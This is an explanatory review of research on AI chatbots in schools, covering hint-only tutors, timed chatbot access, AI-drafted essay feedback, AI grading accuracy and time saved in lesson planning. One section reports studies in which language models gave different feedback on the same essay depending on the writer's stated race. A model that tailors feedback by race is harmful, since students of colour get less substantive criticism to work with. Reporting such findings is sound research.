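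Many tutoring chatbots follow only part of the rule. An instruction like "give hints, never the solution" sets one level of help for everybody, so a student who has failed five times gets a sixth hint, and a student who no longer needs hints can keep asking for them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had examined whether a guardrailed tutor changes its help as a student stays stuck.

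Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the underlying problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. A student who gets too much help skips the thinking that produces learning, and one who gets too little wastes time, practises mistakes or gives up. Koedinger and Aleven had no formula for the right amount, which depends on the student and the material and changes as the student improves.

Beginners often need a lot of help. Solving an unfamiliar problem means keeping the goal, the current step and several possible next steps in mind at once, which leaves little attention for noticing the method. A worked example shows the method, so the beginner can concentrate on why each step follows from the one before. An advanced student already knows the method, so reading it again adds nothing and takes the place of practice in recalling it. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues tested this in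 2001 with trade apprentices. Those who studied worked examples did better at first, but once the apprentices gained experience, solving problems worked better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

The two findings are compatible if worked examples gradually give way to problems. Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson proposed starting with a complete solution, then leaving out one step for the student to fill in, then two, until only the problem remains. A guardrail that forbids full solutions rules out the start of this sequence, which helps beginners most.

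### One algebra mistake, three replies

Suppose a student who has just learned about brackets is solving 2(x + 4) = 14. She multiplies the x by 2 but not the 4, writes 2x + 4 = 14 and gets x = 5. The answer is a whole number, so it doesn't look wrong.

A general-purpose chatbot will normally tell her that x = 3 and show the working (2x + 8 = 14, so 2x = 6). If she compares this with her own lines, she will see an 8 where she wrote a 4 and may learn a good deal from that, but if she only wants to finish her homework, she will copy the answer.

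A tutoring chatbot might give a chain of hints instead. In older tutoring software the chain usually had three levels. The first hint pointed to the mistake ("Look again at how you removed the brackets"), the second stated the rule ("The number outside multiplies everything inside") and the third, which designers call the bottom-out hint, gave the step itself, 2(x + 4) = 2x + 8. A student who knows the rule but slipped probably needs only the first hint. A student who never understood the rule may guess, trying 2x + 6 and then x + 8, or rush to the last hint. If the chatbot has no bottom-out hint, as in Khanmigo's original design, she can stay stuck until she gives up.

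The chatbot could also show her the complete solution, with a reason for each line, then set 3(x + 6) = 30 and give no help until she has answered. She will write 3x + 18 = 30 and get x = 4 if she has understood, or write 3x + 6 = 30 and get x = 8 if she still forgets to multiply the second term. Her answer shows whether she learned anything from the solution, which the bare answer or hints alone can't show. This approach also takes longer, and she has to be willing to do another problem.

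### Hints against explained answers

Koedinger also worked on one of the more direct comparisons of hints with answers. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American college students online, with an average age of about 32. The students practised on 13 tasks about when to combine words with pictures in teaching materials, and GPT-5 commented on each answer. Half immediately got the correct answer with an explanation. The others first got encouragement and hints, and saw the explained answer only if they answered incorrectly again.

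Students who got the answer at once scored 11.24 out of 20 on a test straight afterwards, compared with 10.40 for students who got hints first, a gap of about 0.3 SD. The hints group found the feedback more encouraging and felt more independent, but reported more mental effort. Both groups spent roughly half an hour on the tasks.

Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed through the hints to reach the answer. Students in the hints group submitted three or more answers on more tasks (2.1 against 1.5), and those who often did this scored lower. But this can't be the main explanation, because in their analysis the benefit of feeling encouraged roughly offset the harm from repeated submissions, leaving most of the loss unexplained.

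Some of the immediate-answer group's 0.84-mark advantage may come from extra explanations, rather than from hints being a poor way to correct mistakes. When students in that group were right the first time, GPT-5 still explained why. In the hints group, it praised them and offered advice for further learning, but didn't explain why they were right. Students averaged only about 1.6 submissions per task, so many must have been right the first time, sometimes by guessing.

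Walker and colleagues liken the immediate answers to those of a general-purpose chatbot and contrast the result with the Turkish one. Their comparison leaves out that Cao's students had to submit an answer of their own before they saw the correct one, whereas GPT Base's users could ask for the solution without trying. The Turkish trial didn't test only the difference between hints and answers either, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions, while GPT Base often got the answer wrong.

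Explanations seem to help students more than answers alone. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2025), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had 1,200 people practise maths problems. Those who saw GPT-4's explanations learned more than those who saw only the correct answers. Even explanations with errors helped more than answers alone, though less than correct explanations. In a trial with 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, summarised in the Stanford review, a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step also raised performance more than one that gave only the solution.

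The effects of hints and answers may vary with prior attainment. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a five-week physics experiment with 121 Chinese high-school students. Low achievers improved by 0.67 SD when they received AI-generated hints towards a solution, and middle achievers declined by 0.54 SD with the ordinary answers in their workbook. The low achievers' gain seems to conflict with the idea that weaker students need full solutions, but low achievers aren't necessarily beginners. They may have sat through the lessons and remembered part of the method. Dividing 121 students by attainment also leaves small groups, so neither result is a sound basis for policy.

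So hints are not generally better than answers. A teacher choosing between them should ask whether students will have tried the problem first, and whether the answer comes with an explanation they have some reason to read.

### Coaching students on how to study

Some designers let the chatbot give answers as usual and add coaching. Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, tested this with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, who studied physics or English with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For some students, the chatbot added messages about why the material was useful. For others, it added messages suggesting learning strategies. The rest used standard ChatGPT.

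Neither kind of coaching significantly improved students' knowledge, effort, interest or use of strategies. Students who got the strategy messages found the material less relevant. With about 80 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, but its results give no reason to expect a large one. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

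In a policy paper presented in April 2026, Fütterer's team still argued that students should use AI as a learning coach and not as a shortcut to finished solutions (University of Tübingen, *AI in schools*, 2026). The aim is sensible, and the team drew on research beyond its own trial. But the trial was a fair attempt at one version of such a coach, and the students learned no more with it.

The benefits of coaching may also take time to appear. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compares a programming tutor that led students through reflective dialogue with one that helped them improve their prompts. Students with the reflective tutor did worse on the tasks at first but were learning more by the third session, so a one-session trial would have favored the other tutor. However, the learning advantage appeared in only one session, and there was no group without a tutor for comparison.

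### Guardrails against no chatbot

Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial at the Technical University of Munich in which 452 students on an introductory programming course did a 90-minute Java exercise with unrestricted ChatGPT, with no AI, or with Iris, a tutoring chatbot that gives hints and counter-questions and avoids full solutions. Students with either tool did better on the exercise than students with no AI. On a supervised test without AI, the Iris group gained 0.07 SD less than the no-AI group and the ChatGPT group gained 0.01 SD less, differences too small to matter.

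In Munich, ChatGPT did no harm, so the guardrails had none to prevent, and they added no gain. One 90-minute exercise may be too short for any of the tools to make much difference. But a semester-long trial with 155 American discrete mathematics students, listed by Walker and colleagues, had a similar outcome. Early access to an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on unassisted exams.

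The best counterexample, also in the Stanford review, is a trial with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan. Students who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and comments on the replies, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both those who got feedback from classmates and those who got no extra help. A questioning chatbot may suit argumentation better than Java or algebra because there is no single answer to withhold.

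Guided chatbot use also looks promising in undergraduate statistics, though the evidence is weak. In *Beyond Access* (2026), students who used a chatbot with guidance averaged 70 on the final exam, while those who used one without restrictions and those who used none both averaged 56. The differences are not statistically reliable, and students were grouped by how they used chatbots, if at all, so keener students may have ended up in the guided group.

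### Making students try first

A teacher can also leave the chatbot as it is and control when students may open it. This draws on Manu Kapur's theory of "productive failure", in which struggling with a problem before instruction prepares a student to understand the explanation. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first.

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested a program that decided when to unlock a chatbot. They had 105 university students in Barcelona read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer multiple-choice questions on each. Some students could use the chatbot, Mistral 3 14B, throughout, and some could not use it at all. For the rest, the program tracked wrong answers, time spent and earlier use, and unlocked the chatbot when it estimated that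 help would do more good than harm. Rotter and colleagues had trained the program on simulated students, rewarding it for granting access after a struggle and penalising it for doing so too soon. After a drawing game meant to clear their short-term memory, all the students took a test without AI.

| Chatbot access | Requests per student | Test score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 11.25 | 4.03 |
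| When the program allowed it | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| None | 0 | 5.25 |

Students with timed access did better than those with free access by about 0.6 SD, but no better than those without a chatbot. How students used the chatbot may explain these results. In the timed group, 43% never used it, so that group was fairly close to the one without a chatbot. Students with free access asked it to summarise the texts, which nobody in the timed group did, presumably because the timed group had already had to read them.

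Rotter and colleagues nevertheless advise against banning chatbots entirely, partly because the timed group made fewer mistakes during practice than the group without AI. But mistakes made with help available measure performance rather than learning, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of men and women in each group. The gap between free and timed access is also less certain than it looks, because everyone in a session had the same kind of access and there were only nine sessions. Unusually tired or lively students in one session could have shifted their group's average. The experimenter also urged students to use the chatbot whenever they had it.

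Other studies of timing disagree, according to Walker and colleagues' summaries. In Germany, 334 university students studied economics for 25 minutes. Those who could use a GPT-4 chatbot throughout did better than those who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups did better than students with only a textbook. But waiting differs from attempting a problem first, because a student reading about a new topic may have nothing to attempt yet and loses 40% of the time for asking questions.

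*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) comes closer to a real attempt-first rule. Graduate students in an American data science course wrote hints for debugging code. One group saw GPT-4's hints only after submitting their own, another could see them immediately, and a third had no AI. The group that wrote first produced better hints and identified errors better, but took longer. Scores on a later test did not differ significantly, but only 55 students were left in that comparison, 15 of them from the group that wrote first, so a moderate gain would have gone unnoticed.

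Having students try a question before consulting a chatbot may change their attitudes more reliably than their test scores. In an American visual analytics course with 42 students, those who had to answer first rated AI as less credible than those with unrestricted access did. Students who already have an answer can check the chatbot's against it, which is useful even if they learn no more of the subject.

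### The other chatbot

Even good guardrails apply only inside the product that has them. A student whose tutoring chatbot refuses to solve 2(x + 4) = 14 can paste the equation into a general-purpose chatbot. Students of the ALEKS maths platform seem to have done something like this with their word problems. In one survey of college students in science and engineering, cited in the study of student impasses, 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers. In some products, students can also switch off the teaching mode.

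This limits the benefit a school can expect. Suppose 20 students in a class of 30 copy their homework from ChatGPT and each loses 0.2 SD, roughly the loss in Turkey. The class average falls by 20 × 0.2 / 30, or 0.13 SD. If the teacher introduces a tutoring chatbot that does no harm and a quarter of the copiers switch to it, the average loss shrinks only to 0.10 SD, because the other 15 students still copy.

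Students can also press the tutoring chatbot itself for answers. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that a written instruction isn't enough to make a capable model reliably withhold answers from a frustrated student. Pisan's programming tutor adds an ordinary program that caps the help allowed in each reply, a filter that removes solution code, and a second language model that checks risky replies. Once the tutor stopped giving away whole solutions, it named the exact bug, and once it stopped doing that, it supplied too many general facts. The final version met all of Pisan's criteria for withholding, but that doesn't show that students learn more from it. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) makes the same point about such tutors in general.

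Students may also look for ways around access locks. One of Rotter's participants worked out that wrong answers unlocked the chatbot and was "tempted to answer wrong purposely". It is hard to distinguish honest attempts from random clicks just by counting attempts.

Teachers have more control over the assignment than over the software. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes a set-up that requires students to commit to an answer and their reasoning before they consult the chatbot. Its designers found that a prompt could not guarantee this, so they wrote the requirement into the assignments. Teachers can see whether an attempt is genuine when students work on paper in class, but they mostly can't for homework, because a chatbot can also write a plausible first attempt.

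Teaching students how to write prompts may help when they use chatbots without a teacher present. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory computer science course at a North American university, in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Knowing how to ask for a hint removes one obstacle, but it doesn't make a student want one late at night with an assignment due.

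For the bracket mistake, a teacher could have students try the equation on paper, let them ask a chatbot for a full explained solution, and then have them solve 3(x + 6) = 30 by hand with their laptops shut. This plan needs no guardrails and would work with any chatbot accurate enough to solve the equation, but it does need a teacher in the room and some time to read thirty answers.

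## Feedback on students' work

Essays take far longer to read than answers to an equation. A teacher who has four classes of 30 and spends ten minutes on each essay needs 20 hours to comment on one assignment. Many students therefore wait weeks for comments or get only a mark. Supporters of chatbots argue that feedback helps students learn, that teachers can't give enough of it while students still remember the work, and that a chatbot can draft it in seconds.

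Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled decades of experiments in 1996 and found that feedback raised performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Feedback tended to work worse when it drew attention to the person instead of the task, as praise often does. Giving students more comments therefore helps only if the comments are good.

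Feedback shows a student what to change, while a grade records how good the work was. A student can question or ignore a bad comment, but a wrong grade may affect which course they can take next. Grades can also make feedback less effective. In a 1988 experiment with Israeli schoolchildren, Ruth Butler found that pupils who got only comments did better on later tasks than pupils who got grades, with or without comments.

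A chatbot can send comments straight to the student or draft them for a teacher to edit and send. Comments sent straight to students arrive immediately and take almost none of the teacher's time, but nobody checks them. Most tools in the trials below pass the student's work and some instructions to a language model and return its comments, with no conversation. These comments are called AI feedback here.

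### What a useful comment contains

In an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, a student wrote that a tax on water would reduce the demand for it. Economists would say that the tax reduces the quantity demanded, because people buy less at a higher price. They use "demand" to mean how much people would buy at every price. One teaching assistant only told a student who made this mistake the right term. Another, who had draft feedback from GPT-4o, asked the student to explain the difference between the two terms and suggested drawing the market on a graph.

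In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared comments that teaching assistants wrote with GPT-4o's help with comments they wrote alone. The researchers sorted the comments into summaries, praise, problems and solutions. Earlier research had linked the last two to better revisions. They also rated whether each comment was accurate, was supportive, told the student what to do next, and left the student some thinking to do. Comments written with GPT-4o's help scored higher on all four ratings. For example, 89% of them gave the student something to act on, compared with 76% of the comments assistants wrote alone.

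Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these ratings, and they agreed closely with those of two researchers on a sample. But Lu and colleagues had told GPT-4o to ask questions without revealing the answer, and then counted this as a mark of quality. The comparisons of hints and explained answers showed that students don't always learn more when the answer is withheld.

The assistants' edits show where GPT-4o's drafts fell short. One student called oat milk and almond milk "substitutes" when the marking criteria required "substitutes in consumption". GPT-4o's question was too general to tell the student what was missing, so the assistant added "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, GPT-4o raised each missing point separately, and assistants replaced these comments with one about the concept. They also shortened drafts they thought students wouldn't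 read to the end.

Schoolteachers have raised the opposite worry, that AI feedback can be too specific. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), a set of case studies of the CyberScholar tool, students liked the tool's detailed suggestions, but some teachers feared that these left students less to work out for themselves. One teacher said that students "still need to do the heavy intellectual lifting".

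### Drafts for the teacher

The Michigan trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students drafted an essay, got comments and handed in a revised version, then did the same for a second essay. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which assistants would have GPT-4o's suggestions for the first essay, and the groups swapped for the second. For each of about 35 marking criteria, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the criterion and suggested a comment, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore.

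Assistants with suggestions gave an average of 10.5 comments on first drafts of the first essay and 15.1 on those of the second, while assistants without suggestions gave 6.6 and 7.5. Both groups took about the same time. Between draft and revision, scores rose by 23 percentage points for students whose assistants had suggestions and by 17 for other students. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the benefit at 5 points, or roughly two more criteria met.

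The reported effect of 0.50 SD seems high. Final scores had an SD of about 17 points, so a difference of 5 points is only about 0.3 SD. The 0.50 may come from dividing by a smaller figure, such as the variation left after accounting for first-draft scores.

The scoring method may also have inflated the benefit. GPT-4o scored the essays with the same procedure it used to suggest comments, so students who got its suggestions were fixing the same gaps that it later checked for. A human expert who marked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of its judgements, which suggests that the scores have some validity. But Lu and colleagues don't report whether the benefit also appears in the expert's marks.

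On a quiz the day after the revised essay was due, the two groups did about equally well. The analysis adjusts for the quality of the revised essay, which could hide learning that came from revising well. But a revision that scored 10 points higher was associated with a quiz score less than one point higher, so a 5-point improvement would account for less than half a point. Lu and colleagues suspect that students got too little practice, since a revision gives them one chance to apply each idea. Students can also fix an essay by following a comment without understanding the reason for it. Because students revise with help, a teacher has to set a new task to find out whether the comment taught them anything.

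The assistants reversed 11.3% of GPT-4o's judgements, or nearly three per essay. The expert disagreed with about 15%, or around five per essay. Some mistakes therefore probably reached students, although the expert may sometimes have been wrong. Reversals on first drafts fell from 4.7 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second, which Lu and colleagues attribute to clearer criteria. For example, one criterion had asked students to say why a public good has free-riders, and the new version explained that free-riders are people who benefit without paying. The assistants may also have begun to check less carefully.

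At Michigan, the assistants had to comment on every essay. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied a machine-learning course at Princeton where comments were optional and rare. In autumn 2025, 11 teaching assistants graded 2,828 homework answers from 88 students. For a random half of the answers, they saw a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini, but only after grading.

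The drafts raised the share of answers that got a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22% to 32%. Experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same score. They preferred the comment from the AI-assisted group in 65 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the other comment in four. Students rated comments from the two groups equally useful. Mahinpei and colleagues did not measure learning.

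Assistants spent 10.6 seconds longer on each answer that came with a draft. Since the drafts led to about one extra comment for every nine answers, each extra comment took roughly a minute and a half of an assistant's time. That seems a small amount of time, but the assistants' interest faded. They used the drafts in 60% of the comments they wrote on the first homework and in 34% on the fourth. One stopped reading the drafts near the end of term, when the priority was to finish grading.

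### Comments sent straight to the student

Feedback that a teacher has to approve still depends on the teacher having time. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested feedback without that step in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*. They had 459 German tenth-graders write an argumentative essay in English and revise it. Half got comments from GPT-3.5, and the others got only a general instruction to revise.

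*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that the AI comments improved students' revisions by 0.19 SD and their motivation by 0.36 SD. Students rated the comments 1.19 SD more useful than the general instruction, an effect about six times as large as the one on their writing. The trial shows that AI feedback is better than none, which matters in classes where students usually get no feedback.

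Meyer's team later compared AI feedback with teachers' feedback. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 received comments on an English essay from their teachers, from GPT-4 immediately, or from GPT-4 after the same delay as the teachers' comments. The three groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or of a later piece of writing. With about 130 students in each group, though, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations might have gone undetected.

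This trial's delayed group is especially informative because speed is one of the main attractions of AI feedback. Students who got immediate comments found them more useful and motivating, but they spent no longer revising and changed no more of their text than the delayed group. In a separate experiment with 148 adults learning to code, those who got delayed comments wrote more complex code. Teachers who take a few days to return comments may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than advocates of chatbots assume, though these trials don't show what happens after a wait of several weeks.

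*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI feedback with comments that educators had written in advance. The participants, 197 American college students recruited online, did 13 exercises on combining words and pictures in teaching materials. For some students, GPT-5 commented on each answer and the software showed the most relevant lecture slide, with optional audio. The other students saw the same written comment whatever they had answered.

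Students in both groups improved, and their final test scores did not differ significantly after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for their initial scores. The AI group found its comments clearer, more specific and less tiring to use. However, "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because a trial of this size can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. The educators were also at a disadvantage, since they couldn't respond to what a student had written. The students took the final test in the same session, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

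The largest field trial of automated essay feedback in schools began before ChatGPT existed. Bruno Ferman and colleagues (2021) studied about 19,000 students at 178 public schools in Brazil who were preparing for the essay in the national university entrance exam. Over a school year, some schools used software that scored and commented on practice essays, others used the same software plus human graders, and the rest used neither. Students with the software scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on the essay. Adding human graders did not increase the gain, even though students thought it made the feedback better.

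Improvement on an exam essay is better evidence of learning than a good revision, because students write the exam essay without help. The effect is modest compared with that of one-to-one tutoring, but the software reached thousands of students who would otherwise have had very little individual feedback. It may also have led them to write more practice essays, so the comments may not account for the whole gain.

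Newer studies lasting a term or more have had mixed results. In Turkey, 28,833 undergraduates on an online economics course took part in a trial of personal messages from GPT-4o that combined feedback, encouragement and study advice. The messages raised midterm scores slightly but had no significant effect on final exam scores. In two quasi-experiments in the United States, sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, a programme that questions students and comments on their reading and writing, did better on state English tests than similar students who did not use it. In one of them, a second test showed no significant difference.

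Students' opinions are a poor guide to whether AI feedback works. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, collected more than 20,000 drafts from nearly 2,000 university students of English, and found that experienced teachers' ratings of the feedback agreed poorly with the students' reactions. Opinions can also change with use. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, found that most appraisals by 283 Estonian students were favourable. Students found the feedback unhelpful about a tenth of the time, and more often towards the end of the semester.

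Others have questioned whether students act on AI feedback as much as on a teacher's. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* takes its title from the conclusion of its randomised study with 70 graduate students. All nine students whom Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed wanted a person to stay involved, although most said they couldn't tell which comments AI had helped to write. Students may care who reads their work even when they can't see a difference in the comments, and labelling comments as AI-generated may put some of them off.

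### The same essay from a different student

A teacher may want a chatbot to adjust its comments to the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how four models do this (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama). They had the models comment repeatedly on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. The essay stayed the same, but the instructions described the writer differently, for example as Black, white, female, unmotivated or learning English. The researchers then looked for words that appeared more often in comments for one kind of student than for another.

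The Hechinger Report described how essays attributed to Black students received more praise from AI models, such as "Your personal story is powerful!" Comments for Hispanic students and English learners focused on grammar, while comments for white students more often addressed evidence and argument structure. Education Week (2026) reported that the models' feedback urged students of colour to "polish" their writing and framed criticism of Asian students in terms of responsibility and respect.

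Some of this adjustment might be sensible. A student who is learning English may well need more help with grammar, and some teachers would offer more encouragement to an unmotivated student. But a teacher can't learn what is wrong with an essay from the student's race. A student who gets praise where a classmate gets criticism of the argument has less to work with when revising.

Tan and colleagues counted words in the comments but didn't have students revise from them, so the effect on students' writing is unknown. Few teachers would tell a chatbot a student's race, and the differences were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan. The risk is greater in school software that holds students' records and can pass them to the model. Models may also infer a student's background from the writing. Newer models are trained on human writing too,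 so they may well have picked up similar patterns.

Earlier studies found that human teachers, especially white teachers, also tended to overpraise minority students' writing and hold back criticism. A chatbot might be no worse than the teacher it assists, but the same model may comment on essays in thousands of classrooms.

Tan advises teachers to review the comments before passing them on. According to the Hechinger Report, reviewing them gives up the speed that makes AI feedback attractive. It would also miss much of this problem, because each comment looks reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only over hundreds of essays. Leaving out the student's name and background takes no extra work and removes the most direct cause.

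### When the comment becomes a grade

Teachers can rely less on a chatbot's marks when the task is more open. Will Yeadon and colleagues (2026) found that AI models ranked students' answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, but the models' ranking of short physics essays had almost no relation to the human one. Stanford's AI Hub for Education summarises the study in the *Teaching* section of its research repository.

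Markus Feser and Paul Tschisgale (2026) tested 11 ways of scoring students' physics explanations with AI. All of them were more likely to underestimate a student's understanding when the writing was poor, and the odds of this were 1.3 to 3.9 times as high as for well-written explanations. At those odds, a method that underestimated 20% of well-written explanations would underestimate between 25% and 49% of badly written ones. A student learning in a second language could therefore lose physics marks because of weak writing.

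Early research on AI essay grading found other distortions. FutureEd, an American education think tank, described a study of about 13,000 essays in which AI marked Asian American writers down, though they still had the highest average scores. In that study and another, which used GPT-3.5, AI gave far fewer top marks than human graders.

Better models haven't removed the difficulty. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to score the 60 essays the expert had scored, agreement with the expert was about 86%, barely higher than GPT-4o's 85%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the criteria, which human markers also disagree about. The Michigan assistants gave more similar scores when they had GPT-4o's suggestions. This is fairer to students in one sense, but if the model is consistently wrong, the assistants may all repeat its errors.

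The Princeton procedure seems a better way to use a chatbot in grading. The assistants graded first and then saw the chatbot's draft, and in 3.9% of cases they said they would have given a lower grade after reading it. A teacher who grades first gets a second opinion without starting from the chatbot's mark.

### What the teacher finds out

Teachers also learn what to teach next by reading their students' essays. If half the class confuses demand with quantity demanded, a teacher who reads the essays will notice. The assistants at Michigan and Princeton still read the work, and several said that the drafts drew their attention to mistakes they had missed. If the comments go straight to students, the teacher may never see which mistakes are common.

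Software companies offer summaries as a substitute. A trial by Lim and colleagues (2026), listed by Walker and colleagues, included 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, a platform for online assignments. Some of the teachers had access to AI summaries of their students' results, which included the average score, common gaps, the names of students who might need help and suggestions for what to review. Over eight weeks, the students of teachers with access started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not improve.

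The summaries had no significant effect on what the teachers did on the platform, so it isn't clear why students did more. The teachers may have reminded students in class, which the platform wouldn't record. ASSISTments reports in its own brief that the least active third of teachers went from about three assignments a month to seven with the summaries, while the most active went from 45 to 41. But teachers whose activity is unusually low or high at first tend to move towards the average anyway, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the summaries.

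An older trial in South Korea had better results. Kim and colleagues (2021) gave 234 home tutors weekly AI reports on their students' progress for 12 weeks, and the students' performance improved. A home tutor can act on a report at the student's next session, whereas a class teacher has to find time for each of thirty students.

Summaries of students' conversations with a chatbot might show more than scores do. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a pilot in which secondary teachers judged more than 140 summaries on five criteria. Half the summaries met all five, and only four failed more than one. That is encouraging, but a teacher who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out. If a chatbot comments on first drafts, the teacher could still read the final versions, or read five drafts from each class before the comments go out. Reading five would be enough to spot a mistake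 that half the class is making, and would take less than an hour.

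## Workload: what happens to the time teachers save

Faster feedback is only one way a chatbot might save a teacher time. Teachers who use AI mostly use it to prepare lessons, and the argument for this doesn't require students to touch a chatbot at all:

1. A chatbot cuts the time a teacher spends preparing lessons.
2. The lessons are as good as before.
3. The time saved improves the teaching or the teacher's life.

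Researchers in England have tested the first two steps in randomised trials. The third is harder to test, partly because "workload" can mean the hours a teacher works, the effort each hour takes, or the kind of work she does. Suppose a chatbot writes a quiz that would have taken a teacher 20 minutes. If she goes home 20 minutes earlier, she works fewer hours. If she phones a worried parent instead, her hours stay the same but the kind of work changes. If she makes three more quizzes while answering emails, each hour takes more effort.

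### Twenty-five minutes a week

Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, report on a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the schools used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). Teachers in the other schools agreed not to use generative AI for these lessons. In the study plan, which has the same title, Roy, Aston and colleagues explain that they assigned whole schools because colleagues often plan together, so a teacher with ChatGPT could have passed material to one without it.

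The teachers used GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT when the researchers designed the trial. Each week they recorded in an online diary how long they spent preparing that week's lessons, including evenings and weekends but not marking or administration. Roy and colleagues expected ChatGPT to add work while teachers learned to use it, so they based the main result on the last five weeks.

In those weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. In its summary, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the English charity that co-funded the trial, gave the result a high security rating, which means it has a lot of confidence in it.

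In *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, Poet and Aston report that teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of their Year 7 and 8 lessons, typically for one or two activities rather than a whole lesson. They mostly asked it to write quiz questions, suggest activities or adapt existing material, for example by rewriting a text for a lower reading age. Some used it to prepare work for a colleague covering their class. They rarely asked it to improve its first reply.

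The saving is surprisingly large for such light use. The teachers taught these year groups for about five hours a week, so if each lesson lasted an hour, the control group spent about 16 minutes preparing each one. Teachers used ChatGPT for about 1.7 of the five lessons, so it would have had to save about 15 minutes on each, nearly all the preparation an average lesson took. Most likely, teachers used it for the lessons that needed the most work. Many schools already had slides and worksheets for every lesson, and a teacher with good slides has little preparation time to save. Teachers also knew which group they were in, so some may have recorded less time because they expected ChatGPT to save it.

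Current chatbots might save teachers more time than GPT-3.5 did. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial, and its *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries* lists GPT-3.5's inability to make images among the reasons teachers used it less. Science lessons need diagrams, and today's chatbots can draw them. But teachers also used ChatGPT less because they already had resources prepared, and a better model wouldn't change that.

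### How good the lessons were

A panel of five science teachers ranked the quality of lesson materials from both groups without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT. They considered clarity, scientific accuracy, suitability for the class, and how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding. Roy and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in quality.

This is weaker evidence than the result on time. Miller notes in *History with HAL 9000* that the panel saw 15 sets of materials from each group, so a difference smaller than around 0.75 SD would not have been statistically significant. ChatGPT could have made the materials moderately better or worse without the panel's rankings showing it. Teachers also chose which materials to send in, and probably sent their best.

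The panel judged the materials after teachers had checked and edited what ChatGPT wrote. Its judgments are therefore relevant to teachers who plan to do the same, but they are weak evidence about unedited output. In the three cases where a panel member questioned the science, the researchers found no errors in the teacher's ChatGPT conversations. Among the 69 teachers who answered a survey at the end, 52% thought their ChatGPT-assisted resources were about as good as usual, 26% thought they were better and 22% slightly worse.

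Roy and colleagues did not measure what pupils learned. They calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on a standard science test. Only about a third of such a test would cover the topics taught that term, so a gain of 0.2 SD on those topics would shrink to about 0.07 SD on the whole test, which would take far more schools to detect. Not testing pupils was sensible, but it means that "no loss of quality" refers only to worksheets and slides. Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) describes a Turkish trial in which students whose teachers had a chatbot felt less motivated to learn.

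### A planning tool for primary teachers

A second trial, in autumn 2025, tested Aila, a lesson-planning chatbot from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides free teaching materials. Oak's entry in a government register, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, lists GPT-4o as the underlying model, though Oak may have changed it before the trial. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, drawing on similar lessons in Oak's collection.

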